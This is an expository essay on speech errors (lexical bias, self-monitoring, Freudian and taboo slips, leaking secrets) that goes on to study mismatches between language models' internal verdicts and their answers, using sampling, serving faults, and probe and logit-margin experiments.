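### Why slips tend to form real words

With the SLIP method, researchers can compare targets that differ in just one respect. Exchanging the first sounds of "barn door" gives two real words, "darn bore", while exchanging those of "bad goof" gives the nonsense phrase "gad boof". Baars, Motley and MacKay found that people made slips that formed real words more often than slips that formed nonsense. Psychologists call this tendency the lexical bias.

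One explanation for the bias toward real words relies on the two-way connections in Dell's model. If the sounds of "mat" become active while someone is trying to say "cat", they activate the word "mat", which activates those sounds further. The sounds of "cag" get no such support because there is no word "cag". On this explanation, the bias arises while the speaker is assembling the word.

The other explanation is monitoring. Speakers check their planned speech before saying it and can stop some errors in time. If the check includes whether the planned form is a real word, speakers will stop "gad boof" more often than "darn bore". The remaining errors will then favor real words even if the process that produced them did not. For example, if a speaker's planned speech contains ten errors that are words and ten that are not, and the speaker stops three of the word errors and seven of the non-word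 errors, a listener will hear seven word errors and three non-word errors.

Baars, Motley and MacKay found a result that seemed to favor a monitor over feedback between sounds and words. Slips showed a lexical bias when the list mixed words and non-words, but not when it consisted entirely of non-words. A monitor could explain this difference, since there is no point in checking for real words in a task that contains none. Feedback should work the same way whatever else is on the list.

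Later experiments confirmed that the list matters but changed what its effect seemed to mean. In *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors*, an early conference report, Corley, Hartsuiker and Martensen asked people to say non-word pairs such as "pood gath", which becomes "good path" if the first sounds are swapped, and "pooth gad", which becomes "gooth pad", not a pair of real words. When the list also contained real words, people made the swap more often on pairs like "pood gath". This difference vanished when the list contained only non-words, as it had in 1975. But word slips had become more common in the mixed list, whereas a monitor that had started to stop non-words there should have made non-word slips rarer. The researchers suspected that people might be misreading the items.

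In *The Lexical Bias Effect Is Modulated by Context*, Hartsuiker, Corley and Martensen (2005) returned to the question partly because another researcher had failed to reproduce the effect of the list. Their two new speaking experiments corrected problems in the original method, and both showed the effect. A separate perception experiment ruled out misreading as the cause. They concluded that speakers suppress word errors when everything on the list is a non-word, because a real word in such a task is a sign that something has gone wrong. On their account, feedback biases planned errors toward real words, and the monitor then applies a standard that speakers adapt to the situation.

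Neither feedback nor monitoring alone seems enough to explain these patterns, though the evidence does not measure how much each contributes. *Relative contributions of feedback and editing in language production* (McMillan, Corley and colleagues, 2005) found that errors are more likely when they sound more like the intended word, both with the SLIP method and with tongue-twisters. McMillan, Corley and colleagues considered this easy to explain by feedback. But similar forms might also be harder for a monitor to distinguish. Levelt and his colleagues used that idea to explain why people say "rat" for "cat" more often than would be expected from how often they say "dog" for "cat".

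Psychologists also disagree about how the monitor recognises an error. One view is that speakers listen to their own inner speech with the same system they use to understand other people. Another is that they detect a conflict between two speech plans that are active at once. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues point out that some people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, understand speech well but miss their own errors, while others understand speech poorly but notice their errors. The conflict view can explain this, but the listening view cannot. Nooteboom and Quené (2020), in *Repairing speech errors*, propose that repairs also come from the competing forms. If the intended word is still active after losing to a competitor, the speaker can use it immediately as a correction. This would explain the quick self-corrections that Corder observed.

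Because speakers monitor their planned speech for errors, slips can follow a pattern for two reasons. Planning may produce certain errors more often, or monitoring may miss certain errors more often. Listeners hear only the errors that are spoken, and either cause could produce the same pattern in them.

### Slips that people learn

The patterns described so far could all reflect the lasting structure of a language. In *Speech Errors, Phonotactic Constraints, and Implicit Learning*, Dell, Reed and colleagues (2000) asked whether a few sessions of practice could change them. In English, "h" occurs only at the start of a syllable and "ng" only at the end. Speakers follow these rules even when they slip, so someone may say "nung" for "nun", but not "ngung".

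The researchers made up further rules of this kind. Participants recited lists of consonant-vowel-consonant syllables in four sessions on different days. In the first two experiments, some consonants occurred only at the start of syllables, some only at the end, and others in both places. For instance, "f" might occur only at the start, although English also allows it at the end. In a third experiment, the permitted positions depended on the vowel. In all three, the participants' slips followed the experiment's rules. A misplaced "f" would tend to land at the start of another syllable, as an "h" always does in English.

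This took fewer than 96 recitations. Onishi, Chambers and Fisher (2002) note that the slips followed the new rules even when they produced syllables that were not in the practice set, so the participants were not just falling back on familiar syllables. They had evidently learned something general about where sounds go. Although they were trying to recite the lists correctly throughout, what they had learned from practising correct syllables shaped their errors.

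People can also learn a particular slip by making it. Humphreys, Menzies and Lake (2010) had participants say word pairs, then tested them on the same pairs several minutes later. Someone who had said "beg pet" for "peg bet" the first time was more than four times as likely to make an error on that pair again. The researchers also had people say "beg pet" when that was the correct response, and this did not lead them to say it later in place of "peg bet". The participants who slipped therefore seem to have learned a link between the intended words and the wrong sounds, rather than simply repeating what they had recently said.

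In a second experiment, the effect had disappeared after 48 hours, and a third showed that extra practice at the task did not explain the disappearance. If people repeated slips because they always found certain pairs difficult, the effect should have lasted. So a slip can make its own repetition more likely for a while without reflecting a permanent gap in what the speaker knows. The fourfold increase also does not mean that the slip became the normal response. If people slipped on 2% of pairs at first, for example, a fourfold increase would still leave 92% of the later responses correct.

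### Calling relatives by each other's names

Some slips recur over years, like the way Amaya's father misnamed his son. This habit is common. In five surveys reported in *All My Children* (2016), Samantha Deffler and colleagues asked more than 1,700 students and online workers about times when someone had called them by the wrong name, or when they had done it to someone else.

When people used the wrong name, it usually belonged to someone in the same group. They called family members by other family members' names, and friends by other friends' names. Names that sounded alike were also more likely to replace one another, but this effect was smaller. We would expect both findings if names were linked in a network through shared meanings and sounds. A parent about to call one child activates the idea of "my child", which also activates the other children's names.

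The surveys relied on memory, and people may remember a wrong name better when it is a brother's than when it is a stranger's. They also give no count of how often the same parents got the name right. Still, they make it plausible that a speaker who knows a child's name can repeatedly get it wrong in the same direction.

### What remains of Corder's criterion

Slips of the tongue are regular in their sounds, their grammar and often their direction, so Corder's claim that performance errors are characteristically unsystematic is hard to maintain as a description of their form. Not all of these regularities are inborn or part of the language, since a few sessions of practice can create new ones. An error can therefore have a learned direction and still be a slip.

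A defender of Corder could reply that he was concerned with how regularly an error occurs. A learner who always uses the wrong verb ending makes the error whenever the occasion arises, whereas a speaker who slips and says "darn bore" gets "barn door" right nearly every time. The experiments largely support this contrast. Healthy adults name simple pictures correctly about 98% of the time, and even researchers who try to cause spoonerisms usually get a few in every few hundred attempts. Humphreys and colleagues made a slip more likely to recur, but their results do not suggest that it would occur every time.

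People with brain damage can make errors much more often. Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim describe a patient with aphasia who named 58% of pictures correctly and produced non-words for 35%. Researchers simulated this by weakening the naming model's connections, especially those between words and sounds, without changing its structure. The model then gave 55% correct answers and 34% non-words. Across 94 patients, the same method accounted for 94.5% of the variation in the proportions of correct answers and of each type of error. The researchers adjusted two connection strengths to fit each patient, so some agreement was expected, but the model also predicted how well most of the patients could repeat words they heard.

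On this account, weak connections can make a person fail on four attempts in ten even though the network that links meanings, words and sounds remains intact. A high error rate therefore doesn't prove that the speaker has the wrong rules. But the patient still named most of the pictures correctly, and the damage weakened a system that had learned the right words. None of these studies concerns a healthy speaker who has the right word available but almost always says a different one because saying it was rewarded in practice.

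## Slips shaped by motives and prohibitions

Many people explain slips of the tongue by wishes and fears, and a strong wish or fear could bias even a healthy speaker's errors consistently in one direction. If a man who is afraid of an electric shock says "bad shock" while trying to read "shad bock", his fear probably contributed to the slip. But he didn't mean to say it, and the fear may only have brought the word "shock" to mind. Psychologists call a slip motivated if a wish, fear or prohibition influenced whether it occurred or what was said. Whether a motivated slip is also in some sense intended depends on what the motive did.

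### Freud's theory of compromise

Sigmund Freud set out his theory of slips in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Life* (1901) and developed it in lectures of 1916–17. One of his examples, reprinted in Language Log's *Freudian slip of the week* (2024), is a president of the Austrian parliament who noted that enough members were present and declared the sitting closed instead of open. Freud thought the president secretly wanted the sitting to be over.

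On Freud's account, a slip involves one intention the speaker is carrying out and another the speaker has suppressed. *Freudian slips revisited* (Reason, 2000) describes this as a struggle between a need or wish and the desire to keep it hidden. In the lectures, Freud called the slip a compromise, "a half-success and a half-failure" for each intention.

Freud knew that people slip more easily when they are tired, excited or distracted, and that they confuse words that sound alike. He argued that these conditions make a slip easier but are not enough to cause one, just as having a path in front of you doesn't make you take it, so there must also be a motive. He admitted that a few slips might have no such motive, though he thought it very probable that they all did.

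The argument about the path is weaker than it looks, because in Dell's model of word selection, random noise is enough to push a speaker toward the wrong word. Norman kept a different part of Freud's theory, the idea that slips come from competition among mental processes that run in parallel, mostly outside awareness. He thought one could understand this mechanism without Freud's claims about what his patients remembered and believed.

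### Matching themes and causes

Freud devoted a chapter of the 1901 book to a single slip. A young man he met on holiday quoted a line of Virgil but left out the word "aliquis", meaning "someone". Freud asked him to say whatever the word brought to mind. The young man divided it into "a" and "liquis", moved on to liquids and the blood of a saint, and eventually admitted he was worried because a woman had missed her period. Freud concluded that this worry had made the young man forget the word.

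In *Freudian Slips and Slips of the Freudians*, the Italian philologist Sebastiano Timpanaro defended a more mundane explanation, that people tend to replace unfamiliar words and constructions with ones they know better. Copyists do this too, and scholars who compare old manuscripts call it banalization. "Aliquis" belongs to an unusual construction in Virgil's line, and a German speaker could drop it without losing much of the sense. Timpanaro argued that in the great majority of slips, Freud's favourable circumstances are the whole cause. He also objected that other words in the line could have led to the same worry. If the young man had forgotten "exoriare" ("arise"), for example, he might have gone straight from it to childbirth.

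The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum made a more general objection in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). Even if the young man's associations led to his worry because it was on his mind, it doesn't follow that the worry caused him to forget the word. The two may match in theme by coincidence, or because somebody kept looking until they found a link. To show that such worries cause such errors, one would have to check whether worried people make them more often than similar people who aren't worried.

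Reason and Freud disagree about what causes slips in speech and action. Freud attributed them to unconscious urges, and Reason offers habit as an alternative. JoHo's *The New Freudian Slip*, a student guide that takes a view similar to Reason's, includes an example from Freud's friend Stekel. On a house call, Stekel held out his hand to a patient and found that he was loosening her dressing gown. Freud saw an unconscious desire in this. But Stekel was used to undoing patients' clothes for medical examinations, so he may have begun the familiar movement out of habit.

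The guide suggests that a slip can be Freudian only if what comes out is less familiar than what the person intended. This test helps rule out habit, which pulls people toward the familiar, but it can't show that a hidden wish caused the slip. An unfamiliar word may also come to mind for an innocent reason, such as the person having just heard it. Linguists with large collections of slips find very few that show any sign of a repressed wish or fear, according to lecture notes in the University of Pennsylvania's *Language Production and Perception*.

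### What a motive could do

A motive might make a competing word more active. In the earlier example from Dell's model, "dog" beat "cat" in about 2% of attempts. Suppose the speaker has been worrying about a dog, and this raises the average activation of "dog" from 0.6 to 0.7. With the same noise, "dog" now wins in about 6.5% of attempts, roughly three times as often, though the speaker never wanted to say it. A newspaper article about dogs could have the same effect, so a motive is only one possible source of this kind of priming.

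A motive might also change how strictly the speaker monitors planned speech. Someone who checks less carefully for a certain kind of word will let more of those words through by mistake, and someone who is anxious not to swear in public will let fewer swear words through. Freud came close to both ideas. *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words* (Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues, 2023) notes that he wrote of an "uninhibited stream of associations" and of a relaxation of the attention that normally inhibits it. The paper compares the stream to spreading activation and the attention to the feedback or monitoring in modern models of speech.

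A speaker might also say something because of what saying it achieves. Thieffry and colleagues retell a 1913 newspaper story about William Spooner, who was supposedly too shy to propose to anyone. Meaning to ask a lady to make tea, he said "Will you take me?" and she accepted. The story sounds invented, but if Spooner had said those words because they would lead to marriage, they would have been selected for their effect. Training pressure on a language model works more like this than like priming, since it strengthens outputs according to the reward they receive.

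It is hard to see how a person could choose words for their effect entirely without intending them. Freud's theory has a similar difficulty. If a slip partly fulfills a suppressed intention, it is an error only relative to what the speaker was openly trying to say. Priming and changes in monitoring don't raise this problem, because neither requires the speaker to intend to say the wrong word.

### Slips about shocks and sex

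Michael Motley and Bernard Baars published an experiment in 1979 that made the kind of comparison Grünbaum would later ask for. They used the SLIP method to induce spoonerisms. Some word pairs could turn into phrases about electricity ("worst cottage" into "cursed wattage") and others into phrases about sex ("past fashion" into "fast passion").

The participants were male undergraduates. One group took the test with electrodes attached. Motley recalls in *What Freudian slips really reveal about your mind* (2016) that the experimenters told these men there was a 70% chance of a shock, which was a lie. A second group took it with an attractive, provocatively dressed woman as the experimenter. A control group took it with an older man present, according to Refinery29's *What It Really Means When You Have A Freudian Slip*.

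The men who expected a shock made more electrical slips, and the men with the female experimenter made more sexual slips. But the men with the female experimenter did not make more slips overall than the control group, whereas distraction alone should have made slips of every kind more common. To use invented numbers, the control group might have made 10 sexual and 10 electrical slips, and the men with the female experimenter 14 and 6.

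The researchers created the fear or attraction and worked out the possible slips in advance, so nobody had to search for a matching theme afterwards. This makes the experiment much better evidence of a cause than Freud's case of the forgotten "aliquis". But it supports only part of his theory. The men who expected a shock knew that they expected one, and had no obvious reason to suppress the thought. So even a thought that the speaker is fully aware of can apparently influence a slip.

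Language Log's account of the experiment mentions two ways this could happen. A wish or fear might prime the matching words, or it might let them skip the usual editing before speech. As with the bias toward real words, the slips alone can't show which. Baars, Motley and Camden (1979), in *Personality and Situational Influences upon Verbal Slips*, focused on the editing. They restated Freud's view as a prediction that speakers check planned words partly for their meaning, by standards that vary with personality and situation. They reported that their test supported this prediction.

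Poscheschnik and Crepaldi (2022), in *Only Chance and Circumstances?*, reviewed research on slips from experimental psychology, accident studies and psychotherapy, and concluded that it seems to support psychodynamic hypotheses "to some extent". Motley and Baars's laboratory work gives good evidence that a fear or attraction can influence which slips people make, but it doesn't show that people must have repressed the fear or attraction for this to happen.

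### Taboo words

Monitoring should reduce slips into vulgar words, because speakers have a particular reason to stop them. In experiments published in 1981 and 1982, Motley, Camden and Baars included word pairs that could slip into vulgar phrases, such as "tool kits" becoming "cool tits". Participants made fewer of these slips than neutral ones. Even when they read such pairs correctly, they took longer to answer and showed a stronger skin response, a sign of arousal. The researchers concluded that speakers had prepared some of the vulgar phrases but automatically stopped them before saying them, without being aware of it.

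Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues found a similar difference in their German experiment. Their 32 participants made neutral spoonerisms on 0.91% of the targets designed to produce them (about 44 slips in total) and taboo spoonerisms on 0.43% (about 21). A fairly small difference in monitoring could explain this. If speakers had planned a spoonerism on 5% of the targets in each condition, for example, they would have had to stop about 82% of the neutral ones and 91% of the taboo ones.

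Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp, focusing on a signal over the front of the head that researchers associate with conflict between possible responses. This signal was stronger between 600 and 800 milliseconds after a word pair appeared if the pair could produce a taboo word. That would fit a speaker holding back a vulgar phrase. But they chose the time window after inspecting the recordings, and the difference was significant at only one of the six electrodes they analysed, so the counts of slips are the better evidence.

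Other laboratories have not reproduced the difference in slips. A 2011 study by Els Severens and colleagues found slightly more taboo slips than neutral ones, and so did Thieffry and colleagues, but neither difference was statistically significant. Thieffry and colleagues tested 55 psychology students in Brussels on 32 French word pairs that could become taboo phrases and 32 that could become neutral ones. The students slipped on only about 1% of trials, making 21 taboo slips and 16 neutral ones.

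With so few slips, a single word pair can strongly influence the result. Nine of the 21 taboo slips in Brussels came from one pair. The researchers think its similar consonants, "b" and "p", made it easy to confuse. Several other pairs with much the same vulgar meaning produced no slips. Motley suggested to them that his experiments had produced more slips because his old display machine made a rhythmic noise.

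The students' silences are more informative. They failed to say anything on 30 of the taboo trials but on only 7 of the neutral ones. One would expect this if they sometimes stopped themselves from saying a vulgar phrase and then couldn't produce the right one in the 2.5 seconds allowed. So they may have monitored taboo words more strictly, even though they didn't make fewer taboo slips. But all the silences came from a dozen participants, some of whom may just have been reluctant to speak.

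### Defensive speakers

Thieffry and colleagues mainly wanted to know what kind of person slips. Following Freud, they proposed that every slip is partly a defence against an unwelcome thought, even if the words seem neutral. They therefore expected defensive people to slip more. They measured defensiveness with the Marlowe-Crowne scale, a questionnaire about common faults, such as having taken advantage of someone. People who deny many of these faults score high.

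The 30 participants with higher scores made 26 slips, and the 25 with lower scores made 11. Most of the difference was in taboo slips, of which the more defensive group made 16 and the less defensive group 5. The evidence is fragile, though. On a two-sided test, the difference in total slips was right at the usual limit of statistical significance. The questionnaire also performed poorly in this sample, with an internal consistency of 0.49, whereas researchers usually want at least 0.7. Internal consistency measures how well people's answers to different items agree, so some participants may have ended up in the wrong group. (In a separate sample of 958 people, the figure was 0.75.)

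The researchers used two other tests to measure the defences directly. In one, participants chose which of two figures looked more like a third. Choosing the figure with the same parts, rather than the same arrangement, counted as loose, associative thinking. In the other, participants matched a word with either a word that reversed its sounds or an unrelated word (in English, for example, "nice" with "sign" or "belt"). Choosing the unrelated word counted as avoiding ambiguity.

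Together, the scores on these two tests accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how many slips people made. They did not predict taboo slips, where a defence against forbidden thoughts would seem most likely to show. Thieffry and colleagues argue that words like "barn door" may be neutral in general but forbidden for a particular person in a particular situation. They mention a bored listener at a conference who wanted someone to close the door and said "close the bore", which is a plausible motivated slip. But their tests did not measure what the neutral phrases meant to each participant. Without such a measure, one could suggest a private meaning for any slip after hearing it, and Grünbaum's objection applies again.

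In *Laboratory induced slips*, a poster for a psychoanalytic conference in February 2025, Thieffry, Fernandes and colleagues explain this pattern by proposing two kinds of censorship. They link neutral slips, which the two tests predicted, to repression. Taboo slips were related only to the Marlowe-Crowne scale, designed to measure the wish to make a good impression. The poster therefore attributes control over taboo slips to social inhibition, which acts just before a person speaks. Its slip counts are identical to those in the 2023 paper, so it appears to use the same data and should not count as a replication.

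People who care more about making a good impression made 2.7 times as many taboo slips per person, but on this explanation they should make fewer, because they should stop more vulgar words. Something else would have to outweigh the stricter monitoring. One possibility is that trying to avoid vulgar words keeps them active.

### Leaking what one is trying to hide

Experiments on secrecy offer some evidence that a prohibition can have this effect. In *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira (2006) asked speakers to describe simple objects so that a listener could identify them. In the key trials, the object might be a triangle, and the speaker could also see a larger triangle that the listener could not. The listener needed only "the triangle" to identify the object, so a speaker who said "the small triangle" revealed that there was a bigger one.

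On half the trials, the researchers told speakers to keep the hidden object's identity secret. Speakers leaked the information more often on these trials, although the instruction should have reduced leaks if they could control what they gave away. The instruction probably drew their attention to the hidden object, which made the difference in size harder to ignore when choosing a description.

Liersch and Wardlow Lane (2012), in *Can you keep a secret?*, found that speakers gave away confidential information most often when they had both an instruction and a financial incentive to conceal it, even though their partners could use the information against them. Liersch and Wardlow Lane attribute this to processes largely beyond the speaker's control, which usually help communication but can also produce "systematic errors that speakers have difficulty correcting".

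Whether a leak is a slip depends on why the speaker fails to conceal the object. "Small" correctly describes the triangle, and the speaker may well have meant to say it. If the speaker was trying to keep the secret and knew the word would reveal the hidden object, but still said it, the leak is a slip in Norman's sense. If the speaker never realised what "small" would reveal, the leak is a mistake in Reason's sense. "Small" is also harder for a monitor to catch than a swear word, which is unsuitable whatever it describes. This may be why a prohibition can reduce taboo slips in some experiments and increase leaks in others.

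The leaks also make it unlikely that speakers chose their words for the effect, because leaks did not become rarer when they cost the speaker money. A secret wish to tell is an unlikely explanation too, since the information leaked was as trivial as the size of a triangle. The experiments give reasonable support to the idea that motives prime competing words and more mixed support to the idea that they alter monitoring. They offer no good evidence that people slip because of what the slip achieves. The men who said "bad shock" gained nothing by it, so that experiment could not have shown such an effect. To look for one, researchers would have to reward a particular slip and see whether it became more common while people still tried to say the right words.

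## Errors between a model's internal verdict and its answer

A language model can contradict its internal verdict without any motive. The program that picks each word may randomly select the wrong one, the software running the model may have a fault, or the model's scores may favour "yes" whatever the question. A random wrong selection usually won't recur when the question is asked again, but a constant bias toward "yes" produces the same answer every time, even when the internal verdict is "no".

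### Unlucky draws

When a program draws tokens at random from a model's probability distribution, it sometimes draws one with a tiny probability. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of such tokens, and their combined probability may be a few percent. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 3% as an example. At that rate, the chance of avoiding them all in a 500-token text is 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or about one in four million.

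Many programs therefore exclude unlikely tokens before drawing. In "top-p" sampling, the program starts with the most probable token and adds others in order until their combined probability reaches a limit, such as 0.99, then draws only from those. This matters more at high temperatures, which shift probability toward unlikely tokens. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), researchers hid 16 values in long texts and asked for each one. At a temperature of 1, the drawing method made little difference. At 1.5, on the same task and texts of a million tokens, unrestricted drawing retrieved 48% of the values, while three strict rules for excluding unlikely tokens retrieved between 73% and 78%.

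An unlucky draw can spoil the rest of an answer, because each drawn word becomes part of the text the model continues. *Control the Temperature* (2025) gives the example of a maths problem that a model solves correctly if the program always takes the most probable token, but gets wrong if the program draws a different number at one point in the solution. The model may then reason correctly from the wrong number, much as Fromkin's speaker chose "an" to suit "arrent". If its internal verdict changes to fit that number, the final answer is not a divergence, because it matches the verdict even though it is wrong.

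Improbable tokens are partly a sign that the model was already unsure, so sampling them doesn't explain every error that appears alongside them. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) found that solutions containing more tokens with a probability below 10% were less accurate. But accuracy also fell when the model's most likely token had a probability below 30%, regardless of which token the program then chose.

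### Faults in the software

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that affected Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault, a misconfiguration on some of the company's servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context, so a person who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply.

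Another fault affected the operation that finds the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. If only that token is missing, the program will tend to choose the second most probable one. The wrong choice would then be predictable, just as "dog" is the most likely replacement for "cat" in Dell's model. It was much harder to predict when the fault would occur, because that depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

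A third fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Together, the three faults looked to users like random deterioration. But once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so anyone who knew which server was answering could have predicted some of the deterioration.

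A commercial service may answer the same prompt differently even when nothing is faulty. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes research from the company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes this mainly to changes in server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly change the rounding in its arithmetic. If two words have almost equal scores, this can change which one scores higher.

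### A model that always answers "yes"

The readout can also fail the same way every time. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters. They gave it premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed.

Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The researchers made the other half by changing one thing in a valid conclusion, usually by reversing a positive or negative claim. In a few cases they rearranged the words, for example by swapping "application" and "module" in a sentence about which had been tested. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right on half. It also answered YES to 503 further invalid conclusions, and changing the order of the two options made no difference.

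The researchers then trained a linear probe on the model's internal state. The arguments had 30 logical structures, and each time the researchers trained the probe on 29 of them and tested it on the one left out. The probe's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.964. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1 and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

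AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three valid conclusions score 5, 4 and 2, and three invalid ones score 3, 1 and 0. There are nine ways to pair a valid conclusion with an invalid one, and the valid one scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is about 0.89. Adding 100 to all six scores would leave the AUC unchanged.

A model can score valid conclusions higher than invalid ones and still give both the same answer, because the answer depends on whether the score passes a threshold. When the model must choose between YES and NO, it answers YES whenever the margin, the YES score minus the NO score, is above zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, valid conclusions usually had larger margins than invalid ones (AUC 0.887). But all 1,200 margins were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES every time.

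### Moving the threshold

If the only fault is the position of the threshold, moving it should correct many of the answers. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold to 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The new threshold was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked just as well, but required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid.

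For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.4, the model answers YES to both when the threshold is zero. Raising the threshold to 2.93 changes its answer on the invalid conclusion to NO, so both answers are correct.

The program always took the most probable word. If it had instead sampled one of the two words at a temperature of 1, the model would still have answered YES to the invalid conclusion in about 92% of runs.

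Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect as fitting a threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to about 82%. The AUC of the margins barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem to have helped mainly by shifting the margins rather than improving the model's logic. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy further, to about 90%, presumably because the reasoning improved the verdict itself.

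The researchers also varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options in five models from three families. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero. Beyond about two standard deviations, it was no better than guessing.

Unlike the patient with aphasia described earlier, who named most pictures correctly, Qwen3-0.6B gets every invalid conclusion wrong, even though its word scores contain most of the information it needs to tell invalid conclusions from valid ones. Errors between a model's internal verdict and its answer can therefore be completely consistent.

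### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information about which conclusions are valid. In miscalibration, the margins rank the conclusions well but all lie on one side of the threshold, so moving the threshold repairs the answers. In concealment, a linear probe can separate valid from invalid conclusions but the margins can't, so recovering the verdict requires access to the internal state. In absence, neither the probe nor the margins can separate them.

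The term "concealment" does not imply that the model is trying to hide anything. The readout reduces thousands of activations to a single margin, so it should be expected to lose some information. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), earlier probes have recovered more grammatical structure and facts from internal states than the next-word predictions contain.

Most of the failure in Qwen3-0.6B was miscalibration. The probe's AUC was only 0.076 higher than the margins' AUC, and the difference shrank to about 0.01 in the versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some concealment remained in the 4-billion version, where the probe had the right verdict on 63% of the model's 82 wrong answers.

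The 8-billion version failed in a different way, by not giving an answer in the required form. When it could write freely, it was right on 85% of the trials, compared with 93% for the 4-billion version, but 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers restricted it to those two words, it was right on 94%, and its margins were well placed.

A second task tested whether the method would find a hidden verdict everywhere. The model read a series of moves by an ant on a grid and judged a claim about where the ant ended up. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the model could not tell from the claim alone whether it was false. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margins and 0.58 for the probe, little better than guessing. On paths of two or three moves, it was 0.59 for the margins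 and 0.70 for the probe. A wrong YES on the longer paths is therefore an error but probably not a divergence, because the model had hardly any internal verdict for its answer to contradict.

### The source of the offset

The base version of Qwen3-0.6B answered YES nearly every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above the threshold. It had been trained to predict text but had not gone through the further training that usually follows, which partly rewards answers that people prefer. That later training could encourage a model to say yes, since people often prefer agreement, but it can't explain the base version's answers. The base version with 4 billion parameters had an average margin close to zero and was right on 91% of the trials.

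Preference training therefore did not create the offset, though it may have enlarged it. The researchers couldn't tell because the base and trained versions responded differently to the format of the prompt. They describe the offset as a property that small models acquire when learning to predict text and that larger models lose. Its cause is still unknown. On this evidence, a divergence can recur in the same direction on every trial even if no one rewarded it.

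Consistent errors can also come from a reversed ranking. In another version of the logic task, the model had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the margins of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that the invalid conclusion had the higher score for "follows" in 97% of pairs. Changing the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking, and accuracy stayed at about 50% when the researchers tried it. Swapping the letters afterwards would fix almost all of the reversal. Villuri and colleagues think the verdict was intact and the model failed to attach it to the right letter, though "B" may no longer have meant "follows" in such an output.

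These results come from artificial tasks in English and from models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The researchers also did not intervene on the activations, so the evidence from the probe is only correlational. Their claim about the threshold is better supported, because when the program has to choose between YES and NO, the margin determines the answer by definition.

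### Disagreement and confidence

Liu and colleagues argued in 2023 that a disagreement between a model and a probe is not necessarily a lie. They divided the cases by confidence. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the model and the probe do well on different groups of questions. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They put this last term in quotation marks because they were not claiming that the model intends to deceive.

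Confident contradictions were rare on a set of yes/no questions from web searches and a set of science questions. The model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A significant number of cases of "deception" appeared only on CREAK, a collection of true and false statements, where the probe also made many errors.

The researchers attribute much of the probe's advantage to better calibration. A well-calibrated predictor is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on labelled examples, as they had the probe, the model's answers became more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK. The probe remained 1.7 points more accurate on the yes/no questions.

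The CREAK results may partly reflect an offset like the one in Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-J, the larger of the two models Liu and colleagues tested, was right on 50.4% of the statements, while the probe was right on 71%. A constant lean toward "true" or "false" would produce a score like GPT-J's. Liu and colleagues did not test for such a lean, but they suspected that better prompts would change the pattern of disagreement, especially on CREAK.

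### Errors in repeated answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) separated occasional errors from persistent ones by having models answer each trivia question 30 times at a temperature of 1. On some questions, a model was nearly always right but made an occasional error, as one would expect from random sampling. On others it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, alternated between a right and a wrong answer, or produced more than ten different answers.

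Probes were then trained to predict from the internal state which pattern a question would produce. They easily identified questions that led to many different answers, with AUCs between 0.84 and 0.90 in the four models, but were much worse at identifying questions with a consistent wrong answer, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.67. The internal state therefore seems to contain less information about persistent errors than about guessing.

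Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among the 30 answers. In one of the models, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including those where the model mostly gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one. The gain was this large partly because the researchers had selected questions the model usually got wrong, which left the probe a lot of room to improve on its usual answer. But the probe still had to pick out a right answer that the model rarely gave, and a random choice would seldom have found it.

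### Right answers that never come out

A model may also fail to produce a right answer even when its internal state ranks that answer first. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, manufacturers, record labels and the authors of books. They collected 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and added the true answer if it had not come up. For each question, they then calculated

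K = (pairs with the right answer ranked higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

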